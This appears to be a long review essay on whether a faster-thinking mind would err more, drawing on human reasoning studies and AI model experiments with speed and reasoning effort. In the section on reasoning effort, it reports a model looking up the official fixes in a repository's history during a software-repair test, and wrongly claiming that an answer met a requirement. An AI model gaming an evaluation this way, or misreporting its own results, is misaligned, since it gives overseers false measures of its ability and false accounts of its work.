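In So and Kwok's study, healthy people who held many delusion-like beliefs were no hastier than those who held few. With the 85:15 jars, 20 per cent of the delusion-prone group decided within two beads, compared with 53 per cent of the others. *Jumping to Conclusions Is Associated with Paranoia but Not General Suspiciousness* (Moritz, Van Quaquebeke and Lincoln, 2012), a larger online survey of 1,899 people, did find a link. People with beliefs typical of psychosis, such as receiving coded messages through the television, decided sooner. Ordinary suspicion, such as thinking that people might be making negative comments about them, was not linked to deciding sooner.

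Lower general intelligence may explain much of why people with psychosis decide on less evidence than other people. In EU-GEI, a study of psychosis in five European countries and Brazil, 817 people in their first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population did one round of the 60:40 beads task. Tripoli and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and country, and found that the patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads and scored nearly 17 points lower on an IQ test. When they also adjusted for IQ, the gap in beads shrank to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that IQ accounted for 79 per cent of the original gap.

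Once the researchers had adjusted for IQ and other differences, the patients' delusions did not predict how many beads they asked for. But in the general population, people with more psychotic-like experiences asked for fewer beads even after the same adjustment. In *Data Gathering Bias*, the odds of an extremely early decision were 8.4 times as high among people in their first episode of psychosis as among healthy people, and still 5.2 times as high after adjusting for IQ, education, cannabis use and other differences.

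For a sped-up mind, the direction of the link with IQ matters more than its exact size. People with higher scores wanted more beads, even though high scorers tend to have short reaction times. Tripoli and colleagues' IQ test included a measure of processing speed, but they didn't report its separate relation to the number of beads. *Psychotic-Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* (Scheunemann, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) reports only weak correlations between processing speed and the number of beads in people with that disorder.

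Other traits may explain early decisions better than speed does. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* links early decisions to poor working memory but not to the need for closure, which is some evidence that not every early decision comes from wanting a quick answer. *Delusional Ideation, Cognitive Processes and Crime Based Reasoning* cites evidence that people who are more willing to question their first intuitions ask for more beads before deciding. A fast thinker may or may not be willing to question theirs.

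### Is the beads task a good measure?

Many healthy people also decide after two beads or fewer, at least in some versions of the task. Scheunemann and colleagues used fish from lakes with an 80:20 mix, and found that 38 per cent of healthy people decided after two fish or fewer when they also had to estimate the probability of each lake. Only 19 per cent of a smaller group did so without the estimates. Pytlik and colleagues found the bias in 53 per cent of 300 patients with psychotic disorders and 41 per cent of 51 healthy people, a difference that could have been chance. If small changes to the task can alter the results so much, the number of beads someone draws is a poor measure of how hasty they are in general.

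Many studies also use only one round, which Moritz and colleagues criticise as unreliable. They recommend asking people how confident they are when they decide, because stopping after two fish is less rash if someone is 90 per cent sure than if they are 70 per cent sure. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* points out that only three of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported the conditions in which people took the test. If patients took it in a busy clinic and healthy people in a quiet laboratory, the setting might explain some of the difference between them.

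### Why comparing people can't settle the question

These findings compare different people, so even a perfect measure of haste would not settle how speeding up one person's mind would affect their mistakes. Skilled typists are often both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a skilled typist who tries to go faster than usual will probably make more mistakes. Comparing typists can therefore give the opposite answer to an experiment on one of them. Similarly, people who are quick on simple tests may do well on hard puzzles because they have better working memory, more education or more patience, none of which someone else would gain from having their brain sped up.

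Training can make the same person faster, but it may not show what an even speed-up of the mind would do. Schirner and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise tests of processing speed get faster at them but don't improve on other tests. This suggests that speed is not the main cause of intelligence. But practice may only teach people shortcuts for a particular test, whereas an even speed-up would make every step of every task faster.

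The natural differences are also small. In von Krause and colleagues' data, someone one standard deviation above the average had about 1.4 times the average drift. If an even speed-up alone explained that difference, k would be about 2, because drift on their scale grows with √k. Nobody can tell from such people how a mind at k = 1,000 would cope with the long waits between beads.

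## Which mistakes would more thinking remove?

Experimenters can give people more time to think and see what changes, rather than comparing quick people with slow ones. A sped-up mind may well use its speed to get more thinking time. At k = 1,000, it could think about a question for a week while ten minutes passed outside. Whether the week would help depends on what kind of mistake the mind would otherwise have made.

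### Guessing again

Suppose people guess how many sweets a large jar holds. Most guess too low, because they can't see the middle of the jar. One woman usually guesses higher than other people do, and her guess also varies from day to day for no particular reason. Her error is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that is stable within her, and momentary noise. If the personal part and the noise are unrelated and each averages zero, the average squared error of a single guess is

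B² + P² + N²

Here B² is the square of the shared error, P² is the average square of the personal part, and N² is the average square of the noise. Averaging t independent guesses by one person leaves an error of B² + P² + N²/t. Averaging one guess each from T people leaves B² + (P² + N²)/T. The table shows these errors when B², P² and N² are 40, 40 and 20.

| Guesses averaged | Squared error |
|---|---|
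| One guess | 100 |
| Two by the same person | 90 |
| A thousand by the same person | 80.02 |
| One each from two people | 70 |
| One each from a thousand people | 40.06 |

At k = 1,000, the woman could make a thousand guesses in the time one used to take, and averaging them would remove nearly all the noise. Two people thinking at ordinary speed would still do better by averaging one guess each. Running a thousand copies of her emulation wouldn't beat the two people either, because the copies would all share her personal error.

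For *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of someone's two guesses was more accurate than either alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that asking yourself again helps about a tenth as much as asking somebody else, or a third as much if you wait three weeks. In the formula, a second guess of your own removes N²/2 and somebody else's removes (P² + N²)/2. These estimates therefore imply that P² is about nine times N² when you guess again immediately, and about twice N² when you wait three weeks.

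A much larger set of guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain. For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors could guess how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the people who guessed closest shared €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed the 1.2 million entries. It measured errors on a logarithmic scale, because people's errors in judging large numbers tend to be proportional to the number. The typical guess was 19 per cent too low in 2013, 32 per cent too low in 2014 and 86 per cent too high in 2015. These figures imply that even in 2015 the shared error was only about a tenth of the total squared error.

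After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that most of the error was personal. P² was about twice N², the same ratio that Vul and Pashler's three-week figure implies. The average of endless guesses by one person would therefore be about as accurate as the average of one guess each from 1.5 people.

Waiting between guesses helped, perhaps because people forgot what they had been thinking. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same moment and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. The part of the correlation that faded had a half-life of about eight days. Even with unlimited waits, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that averaging endless guesses by one person would be no more accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people. Players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed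 from those who didn't. A preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment found no benefit from delay.

If forgetting causes the benefit, a fast mind can get it sooner, because forgetting is a process in the brain and would speed up with the rest of it. In an evenly sped-up emulation at k = 1,000, eight days' worth of forgetting would take eleven and a half minutes. The emulation would still have its personal error.

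People who think longer can also find a better method, rather than just guess again. In 2013, the casino players' average squared error fell from 3.12 on their first guess to 2.73 on their second, although the casino gave them no new information. They may have talked to each other or found a better method. Someone who calculates the jar's volume instead of judging it by eye may reduce all three parts of the error. The formula describes a mind that repeats the same steps, so we need other evidence to know how often people find better ones.

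### Extra time on tests

Giving an average person unlimited time on hard puzzles, as Finney proposed, would provide such evidence, and test designers have run milder versions of this experiment. *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline, 2003) covers 15,948 people taking the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Each took an additional section with either the standard time limit or 50% more time. The extra time added about seven points to scores on a scale from 200 to 800. An applicant running at k = 1.5 would have the same extra thinking time within the standard limit, and could expect a similar gain.

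ETS's *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores* describes an experiment that gave students more time per question on the SAT, a test for American university applicants, by removing questions. One verbal section went from 35 questions to as few as 23. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and maths scores by less than 30. High scorers tended to gain more than low scorers, and students scoring about 400 gained nothing. On the GRE's quantitative section, by contrast, weaker candidates gained slightly more from extra time.

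Both patterns make sense if extra time helps only people who could answer the question but haven't finished. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, and most of them found that extra time helped at least some students. But Cuff and colleagues point out that it can only make up for slowness, not for missing knowledge. A student who has never learned how to solve a quadratic equation may do no better with more time.

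In one of the reviewed studies, Kellogg, Hopko and Ashcraft gave university students a maths test with a tight time limit and then without one. Without the limit, students made fewer errors on some complex problems but just as many on simple arithmetic and complex algebra. Since everyone took the timed test first, practice might explain some of the improvement. A few other studies found that extra time lowered scores. Cuff and colleagues suggest that students with more time may have second-guessed themselves and changed correct answers to wrong ones.

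Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people find the missing piece of a pattern, come closer to Finney's test because they require little prior knowledge. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 French students 18 of these puzzles with no time limit, twenty minutes or ten minutes. The twenty-minute group's accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower than the untimed group's, and the ten-minute group's was 0.59 lower.

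Lack of time explains only part of the lost accuracy. Almost everyone in the untimed group finished within twenty minutes, while students with a twenty-minute limit hurried from the first puzzle onwards and used only ten minutes on average. They were also less accurate than untimed students who had spent the same time on a puzzle, so the limit itself seems to have harmed their thinking, perhaps by making them anxious. Even an emulation with plenty of subjective time might hurry if all it could see was a clock counting down from ten minutes.

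Even with unlimited time, students got only about a third of the hardest six puzzles right. But they took twelve minutes on average over the whole test, and none took much more than half an hour, so this hardly tested how many they could solve if they persisted. They spent less time on the last few puzzles, which Gonthier interprets as giving up. A few people in the same laboratory have spent over an hour trying to solve every puzzle in the full set, but most people apparently have a stopping rule that makes them quit much sooner.

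Some evidence suggests that people would have gained little accuracy by persisting longer. Time limits shortened people's work on hard puzzles more than on easy ones, yet reduced accuracy by about the same amount on both. Gonthier suggests that the long times people spend on very hard puzzles without a time limit bring diminishing returns. That fits the earlier models, in which each further step of thought removes less error than the one before. But we can infer little from this about a mind that could work on a puzzle for a year, because someone who is stuck for an hour might still find the rule the next day.

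### Do second thoughts correct first answers?

The usual version of dual-process theory, a popular theory of reasoning, makes longer thinking sound more useful than this. In this theory, people first get a quick, intuitive answer, which slower deliberation may then correct. If most good answers came from such corrections, a mind with a thousand times as long to deliberate might correct most of its bad intuitions.

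Researchers test the theory with the two-response method. They ask someone for the first answer that comes to mind, then show the problem again and let them think as long as they like before giving a final answer. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments that used this method. Some participants had only three seconds to give their first answer, about as long as other people had needed just to read the problem and click. Some had to remember a pattern of dots, which left them less working memory for reasoning. One experiment used both restrictions, and another only asked people to answer quickly.

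In each problem, an appealing answer conflicted with the correct one. For example, a psychologist picks someone at random from a group of 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and describes them as strong. Many people answer that the person is a boxer. But technicians outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so a boxer is more likely only if "strong" fits boxers more than 199 times as often as technicians. The other problems were arguments like the earlier one about roses and flowers.

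| First and final answer | Group-size problems | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Thinking again corrected only about 15 per cent of the wrong first answers on the group-size problems and 11 per cent on the arguments. It also changed some right first answers to wrong ones, about 10 per cent of them on the group-size problems and 8 per cent on the arguments. Of the correct final answers, 75 per cent on the group-size problems and 88 per cent on the arguments had been correct from the start.

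People with higher cognitive ability seem to do well on such problems mainly because their first answers are more often right. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) found that higher ability predicted being right at once better than it predicted correcting a wrong answer. A uniform speed-up would give an ordinary person more time to deliberate without giving them the first answers of a more able person.

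These experiments measure what people choose to do with extra time, and people may be able to get much more out of it than they do. Bago and De Neys note that people in earlier two-response studies spent little time rethinking. Their own participants were recruited online and paid about 30 to 50 cents, which gave them little incentive to take longer. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer also has no obvious reason to keep thinking, however much time they have.

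*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) gives some idea of how much it would help to be warned that an answer is wrong. In one example of the problems it uses, from an earlier test by the psychologist Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People first got an average of 2.7 out of eight problems right. When the researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average rose to 3.9, which means they corrected about 23 per cent of their errors. A fast mind working alone would get no such warning. Even with the warning, most errors remained, perhaps because people lacked the mathematics or didn't try for long.

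Researchers disagree about whether the correct first answers show real logical intuition. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) raises the possibility that people instead follow some surface feature of a problem that happens to point to the right answer. If so, that feature might mislead them on unfamiliar problems. Either way, people in Bago and De Neys's experiments rarely corrected a wrong answer.

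Other researchers doubt that there are two kinds of thinking to compare. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) argues that important assumptions of the dual-process models are poorly conceived. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between two imaginary shares on the advice of four experts with known track records. They told some people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and others to reflect and take their time.

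The people who took their time made better choices. But the same model best fitted most people in both groups, and those who deliberated showed no sign of switching to step-by-step rules. In this model, the experts' predictions and the two options strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles. Forst and Glöckner cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which telling people to deliberate mainly made them double-check. If deliberation is usually more of the same process, thinking longer will remove a sped-up mind's slips and misreadings, but may leave the errors that the process itself produces.

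### Biases that thinking leaves alone

One such error is myside bias, in which people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own side. In one experiment, researchers told Americans that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. More than three-quarters thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was American.

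Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that intelligence was only very weakly related to how biased people were. The comparison is between different people, so it can't prove that extra time wouldn't help, but it suggests that the bias doesn't come from a lack of reasoning ability. Someone can reason skilfully for hours and never consider how the case would look from Germany.

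People are also poor at noticing their own biases. Emily Pronin and colleagues showed that people tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, an effect called the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. Pronin attributes the effect to people looking for bias by examining their own thoughts, which usually don't reveal it. If that is right, a fast mind could examine its thoughts for a subjective year and become more convinced that it was being fair.

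Thinking longer sometimes makes a view more extreme. *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (Tesser, 1978) reviewed experiments in which some people thought briefly about a person, an object or an issue, while others did something distracting. People who had started with a mild liking or dislike tended to feel it more strongly after thinking, even though they had learned nothing new. Tesser's explanation is that people's existing beliefs guide which thoughts come to mind, so most new thoughts agree with what they already feel.

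This resembles a negative drift in the drift-diffusion model, except that people's own thoughts supply the apparent evidence. Even someone who started with a slight preference for no good reason could end up certain. The experiments lasted minutes, and an emulation at k = 1,000 would get three minutes of thought in less than a fifth of a second. Nobody knows whether its views would keep getting stronger over subjective months, or whether boredom and doubt would stop them. A stronger view may also be correct, and Tesser's experiments mostly concerned likes and dislikes that have no right answer.

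A well-known experiment seemed to show that being good with numbers makes political bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. They told some people that the results were about a skin cream, and others that they were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. To read the table correctly, people had to compare proportions rather than pick the largest number. People who were better with numbers did better with the skin cream. With the handgun ban, they did better mainly when the right conclusion suited their politics, so the gap between the two political sides was larger among people who were good with numbers.

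The result is now in doubt. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the same pattern in a large sample chosen to represent the American public and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. That removes a reason to fear that a cleverer or more thoughtful mind would be more biased. But skill with numbers didn't eliminate the political bias in either study, so these findings give no reason to expect such a mind to be less biased.

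### Are biases part of intelligence?

Perhaps removing these biases would always damage the mind. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises the idea of a machine with general intelligence but without human limitations such as slow thought, emotions and irrational biases. She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that evolved largely to let us live in groups. Its apparent defects may be part of what makes us generally intelligent, though Mitchell says of this, "I can't prove it".

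Mitchell supports the argument with a question from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): "Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?" Hofstadter answered "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly do elaborate calculations, but we can't load our grocery bill into them and read off the total. The part of us that thinks can't access the machinery underneath, and Hofstadter saw no reason why an intelligent program should be different.

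Speed alone would not stop an emulated person from making arithmetic mistakes. The computer running the emulation could add a billion numbers in a second, but the person would add up a bill as people do, carrying digits and sometimes forgetting one. At k = 1,000, they would finish a thousand times sooner and make the same slips. But they could also use a calculator, which removes errors in arithmetic without changing anything in the brain. So even a defect in the way a mind is built needn't appear in its answers.

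Mitchell's claim is harder to judge for biases, because no single experiment could settle it. More able people make fewer errors on problems like the ones about boxers and roses, and ability is hardly related to one-sided reasoning. If biases made people intelligent, we might expect more able people to have more of them. But everyone in these comparisons has the usual biases to some degree, so the comparisons can't show what would happen to a mind with none.

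Training provides a more direct test. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video that explained several biases, including anchoring, the bias blind spot and the habit of looking for evidence that confirms one's beliefs. After a single session with the game, the biases were more than 30 per cent lower at first and still more than 20 per cent lower two months later. The researchers didn't check whether people got worse at anything else, though an hour's game is unlikely to have made them noticeably less intelligent.

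Training can also change first answers. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021), Boissin, Caparos and colleagues briefly explained the bat-and-ball problem to people who had been getting it wrong. Afterwards, many of them solved new versions correctly in their first, hurried response. *Adieu Bias* (2024) applied the same method to French speakers, who gave two responses to each problem both before and after training. A few minutes of explanation can evidently help people more with such problems than any amount of rethinking without help. But it teaches them to solve one kind of problem, and they may gain little on other kinds.

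These results count against the strong form of Mitchell's argument, in which nobody could reduce a bias without losing intelligence. They are still consistent with a weaker form, in which any mind with limited time needs shortcuts. If anchoring comes from stopping early, as some of the earlier models suggest, a fast mind could reduce it by stopping later. Emotions may be harder to do without. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who kept a normal IQ but had blunted emotions and made disastrous decisions about money and work.

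One-sided reasoning may also be useful in the groups Mitchell has in mind. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. If each person finds the best case for their own side and then criticises everyone else's, a group can reach a good answer even though every member is biased. The same habit works badly for someone who reasons alone. An emulation at k = 1,000 whose only colleagues were people at k = 1 would do nearly all of its reasoning alone.

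A fast mind could try to take the other side itself. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite experiments in which averaging two guesses helped more when people had to base the second on different knowledge or assumptions. A fast mind could follow such an instruction in almost no external time, and an hour of training would take it 3.6 seconds. But the bias blind spot makes it less likely to ask for the instruction or the training, so somebody else might have to insist on them.

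## What do AI models show about speed and thinking time?

Nobody can run a person's brain ten times faster, and people who think for longer get tired and bored. Language models, programs that write text one token at a time, are easier to experiment on. An engineer can run the same model on faster hardware, so it does the same steps in less time. A user can also keep the speed the same and have the model write out more reasoning before it answers.

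### The same model on faster hardware

In August 2026, OpenAI began offering a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second. The fast version runs on chips made by Cerebras. Ordinary hardware has to move the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory chips to processor chips for every token. Cerebras keeps them beside the processors, on chips made from whole silicon wafers. According to Cerebras (2026), the fast version has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. If k is 1 for the standard version, it is up to 14 for the fast one.

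Cerebras compared the two versions on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the fast version finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. This is weak evidence, because Cerebras sells the hardware and later described the tasks as a "quality-matched" sample. If it chose tasks on which both versions did equally well, the comparison could not have revealed a difference in quality. A better reason to expect the same error rate is that both versions use the same weights and settings.

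The tasks sped up less than the tokens, probably because the model also had to wait for other programs. If every token came 14 times as fast, those waits would account for about 12 per cent of the original time.

Smaller speed-ups are more widely available. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same speed-up. People may still associate fast AI with careless AI because, according to OpenAI's announcement of the Ultrafast mode, real-time speed used to mean choosing a smaller or more specialised model. A smaller model does less calculation for each token, so its extra mistakes don't come from speed.

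### A fast draft and an exact check

Engineers can also use a small model to speed up a large one without passing on the small one's mistakes. A large model normally has to run a hundred times in sequence to write a hundred tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it. But if someone hands it a draft, it can evaluate every token in the draft at once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this into a method with four steps:

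1. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the program records the probability q that it gave to each possible token at each position.
2. The large model runs once over the whole draft and calculates its own probabilities, p, for the same positions.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the program accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the excess of p over q, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

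Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The small model proposes "yes" 40 per cent of the time, and the program always accepts it because "yes" has a higher probability under the large model. The small model proposes "no" the other 60 per cent of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.3/0.6, or half the time. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, the program rejects "no" and always replaces it with "yes", the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one.

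The final output is therefore "yes" 70 per cent of the time (40 + 30) and "no" 30 per cent of the time, just as if the large model had worked alone. If "no" is the wrong answer, the error rate is still 30 per cent, although the small model alone would have been wrong 60 per cent of the time.

The same holds for any number of tokens. A token is drafted and accepted with probability q·min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). It is chosen as a replacement with probability p − min(p, q), because the chance of a rejection equals the total excess of p over q, which cancels the rescaling. These probabilities add up to p. A poor draft causes more rejections, which reduces speed but not accuracy.

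Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on a model with 11 billion weights that translated English into German, with a draft model about 140 times smaller. The method made translation 2.6 times faster when the program drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 3.4 times faster when it always took the most likely token.

This isn't an even speed-up, since the calculations happen in a different order and the computer does more of them in total. The errors stay the same only because the large model checks every token by an exact rule. A hurried person who goes with a first guess also relies on a quick draft, but has no such rule for deciding whether to keep it.

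### What more reasoning adds

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before answering. Raising it gives the model more steps, so the answer takes longer if the model's speed stays the same.

*Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's results for its V4.1-Flash model on eight reasoning tests, where higher effort used about 2.5 times as many tokens. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a test of whether models can identify a word's sense in a sentence. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), AI agents run simulated experiments, and in some tasks they start with a physical model that omits a mechanism they should notice. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science and computing, including 89 command-line tasks.

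| Model and task | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano, word senses | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5, word senses | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.3, word senses | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, naming the missing mechanism | 35% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line jobs | 85% | 82% |

More reasoning usually helps, but the amount varies widely. On word senses, it helped the weak model far more than the strong ones, which had little left to gain. Claude Opus 5.5 improved almost entirely before the highest setting, with 92 per cent at the level below. Long reasoning didn't help every model notice the missing mechanism. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task at its ordinary setting, nearly as many as Opus at its highest, but its estimates included the true value in only 38 per cent of the tasks with faulty physics.

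The fall for GPT-5.6 Sol in the last row may be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues raised its effort from high to extra high, it solved five new jobs but failed eight it had solved before. They ran each job only once at each setting. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving each of the 89 jobs at either setting would also solve about eight at high effort and then fail them at extra high. In a check on another test, with four runs per job, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them.

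Some gains from extra reasoning are also misleading. In a test of software repairs, the official solution was still in the project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 16 per cent of tasks at low reasoning effort and 75 per cent at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

More checking didn't always catch mistakes. Models at higher effort spent a larger share of their time verifying their work, even on tasks they failed. On one DNA task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort incorrectly reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, while the low-effort run passed. Sun and colleagues found that starting with the lowest effort and raising it only after an outside check found a mistake did at least as well as always using the highest effort.

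### When longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote very easy questions with distracting details to find out where more reasoning lowers accuracy. One type gives you an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest responses to 30 per cent in its longest.

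The evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. R1's large drop in accuracy appeared only when the researchers let it choose how long to reason, gave it each question five times and compared its shorter and longer responses. A response may have been long because R1 had already gone wrong, much as doctors spend longer on cases that puzzle them. Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning even when the researchers told it how much to reason, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of its mistakes.

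The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distracting details and tried to use them all. In another task, Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their real grades largely fixed this.

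Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. But other researchers have found similar declines on ordinary problems. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra reasoning starts to hurt at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

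*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured what would have happened if models had stopped reasoning sooner. The researchers interrupted six freely available models at successive points in their reasoning and had them answer immediately. On average, the models' final accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below its peak. This probably overstates the harm of reasoning longer, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck. Most of the later steps made no difference to accuracy.

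### Dropping good ideas too soon

A model can reason for a long time overall and still give each idea too little time. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this "underthinking" and reports it in models similar to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. When these models answered wrongly, they used 3.25 times as many tokens as when they answered correctly, and switched between lines of thought about five times as often. Some of the lines they abandoned were promising.

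Frequent switching may result from difficulty as well as cause failure. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that models dropped ideas hastily more often on harder problems, and someone who has no good idea will tend to try several. Even so, because of underthinking, the total amount of thought is a poor measure of haste. A mind needs a stopping rule for each approach as well as one for the whole problem. At k = 1,000, a person who always gives up on an approach after five subjective minutes could try a thousand approaches in five minutes of external time and never get far enough with any of them.

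### Answering before the evidence is in

Models also commit to an answer too early when information arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models could usually do and had a simulated user reveal the details one at a time. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He needs five hours, but a model that answers before the melting is mentioned will get three.

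Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was an average of 39 per cent lower when models received a request one piece at a time instead of all at once. Models did nearly as well as usual when they received all the pieces together, so the broken-up wording was not the problem. When the pieces came separately, models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, attempt a full answer too soon and then rely on it. Repeating all the details at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full request, 59 with the details in pieces, and 77 after the final reminder. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

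*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that an early, tentative answer isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users never corrected the models' wrong assumptions. That is fair, since a real person who heard "three hours" would probably mention the melting. But the objection doesn't explain why models did so much worse even after they had been given all the information.

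Newer models still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did 14 to 22 percentage points worse when they got instructions in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave models documents to consult, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100.

Medical diagnosis is a closer match to the beads task. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings. After each finding, a model could wait for the next or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other AI models had marked the point where the findings first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one.

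In seven models, extra reasoning made premature inference much more common, raising the share of diagnoses that came before the marked point to between 94 and 99.7 per cent. For Qwen3.8-27B, that share rose from 37 to 94 per cent, and accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73 to 37 per cent. Extra reasoning may produce a more convincing story about the evidence without adding to it.

Feng and colleagues then took the cases in which models had answered too early without extra reasoning, and blocked any diagnosis before the marked point. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, so the models could often use the later evidence when forced to wait for it. A hospital couldn't copy this method, because it depends on knowing when the evidence will be sufficient. But the researchers also built a system that looked up how to tell similar diseases apart and required a separate check, with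 quotations from the patient's record, before it accepted a diagnosis. This raised the accuracy of five models by 12 to 51 points.

Waiting too long was also a problem. Without the added system, Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11 per cent of cases, but it never gave a diagnosis in 60 per cent. Some of the marked points may be wrong, since doctors did not set them.

In other medical tests, models answered when they should have held back. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice questions, and five leading models still chose one of the wrong options 55 to 81 per cent of the time. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged this, but the models also gave inappropriate answers to 78 per cent of 191 open questions that doctors had written to catch them out. In an example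 from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock without asking for any laboratory tests and missed the patient's leukaemia.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and answer anyway, because its training favours giving a response. So a model that answers too soon isn't necessarily overconfident, and better estimates of its own confidence wouldn't help in these cases unless it used them to decide when to stop thinking.

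### How much of this applies to a human-like mind?

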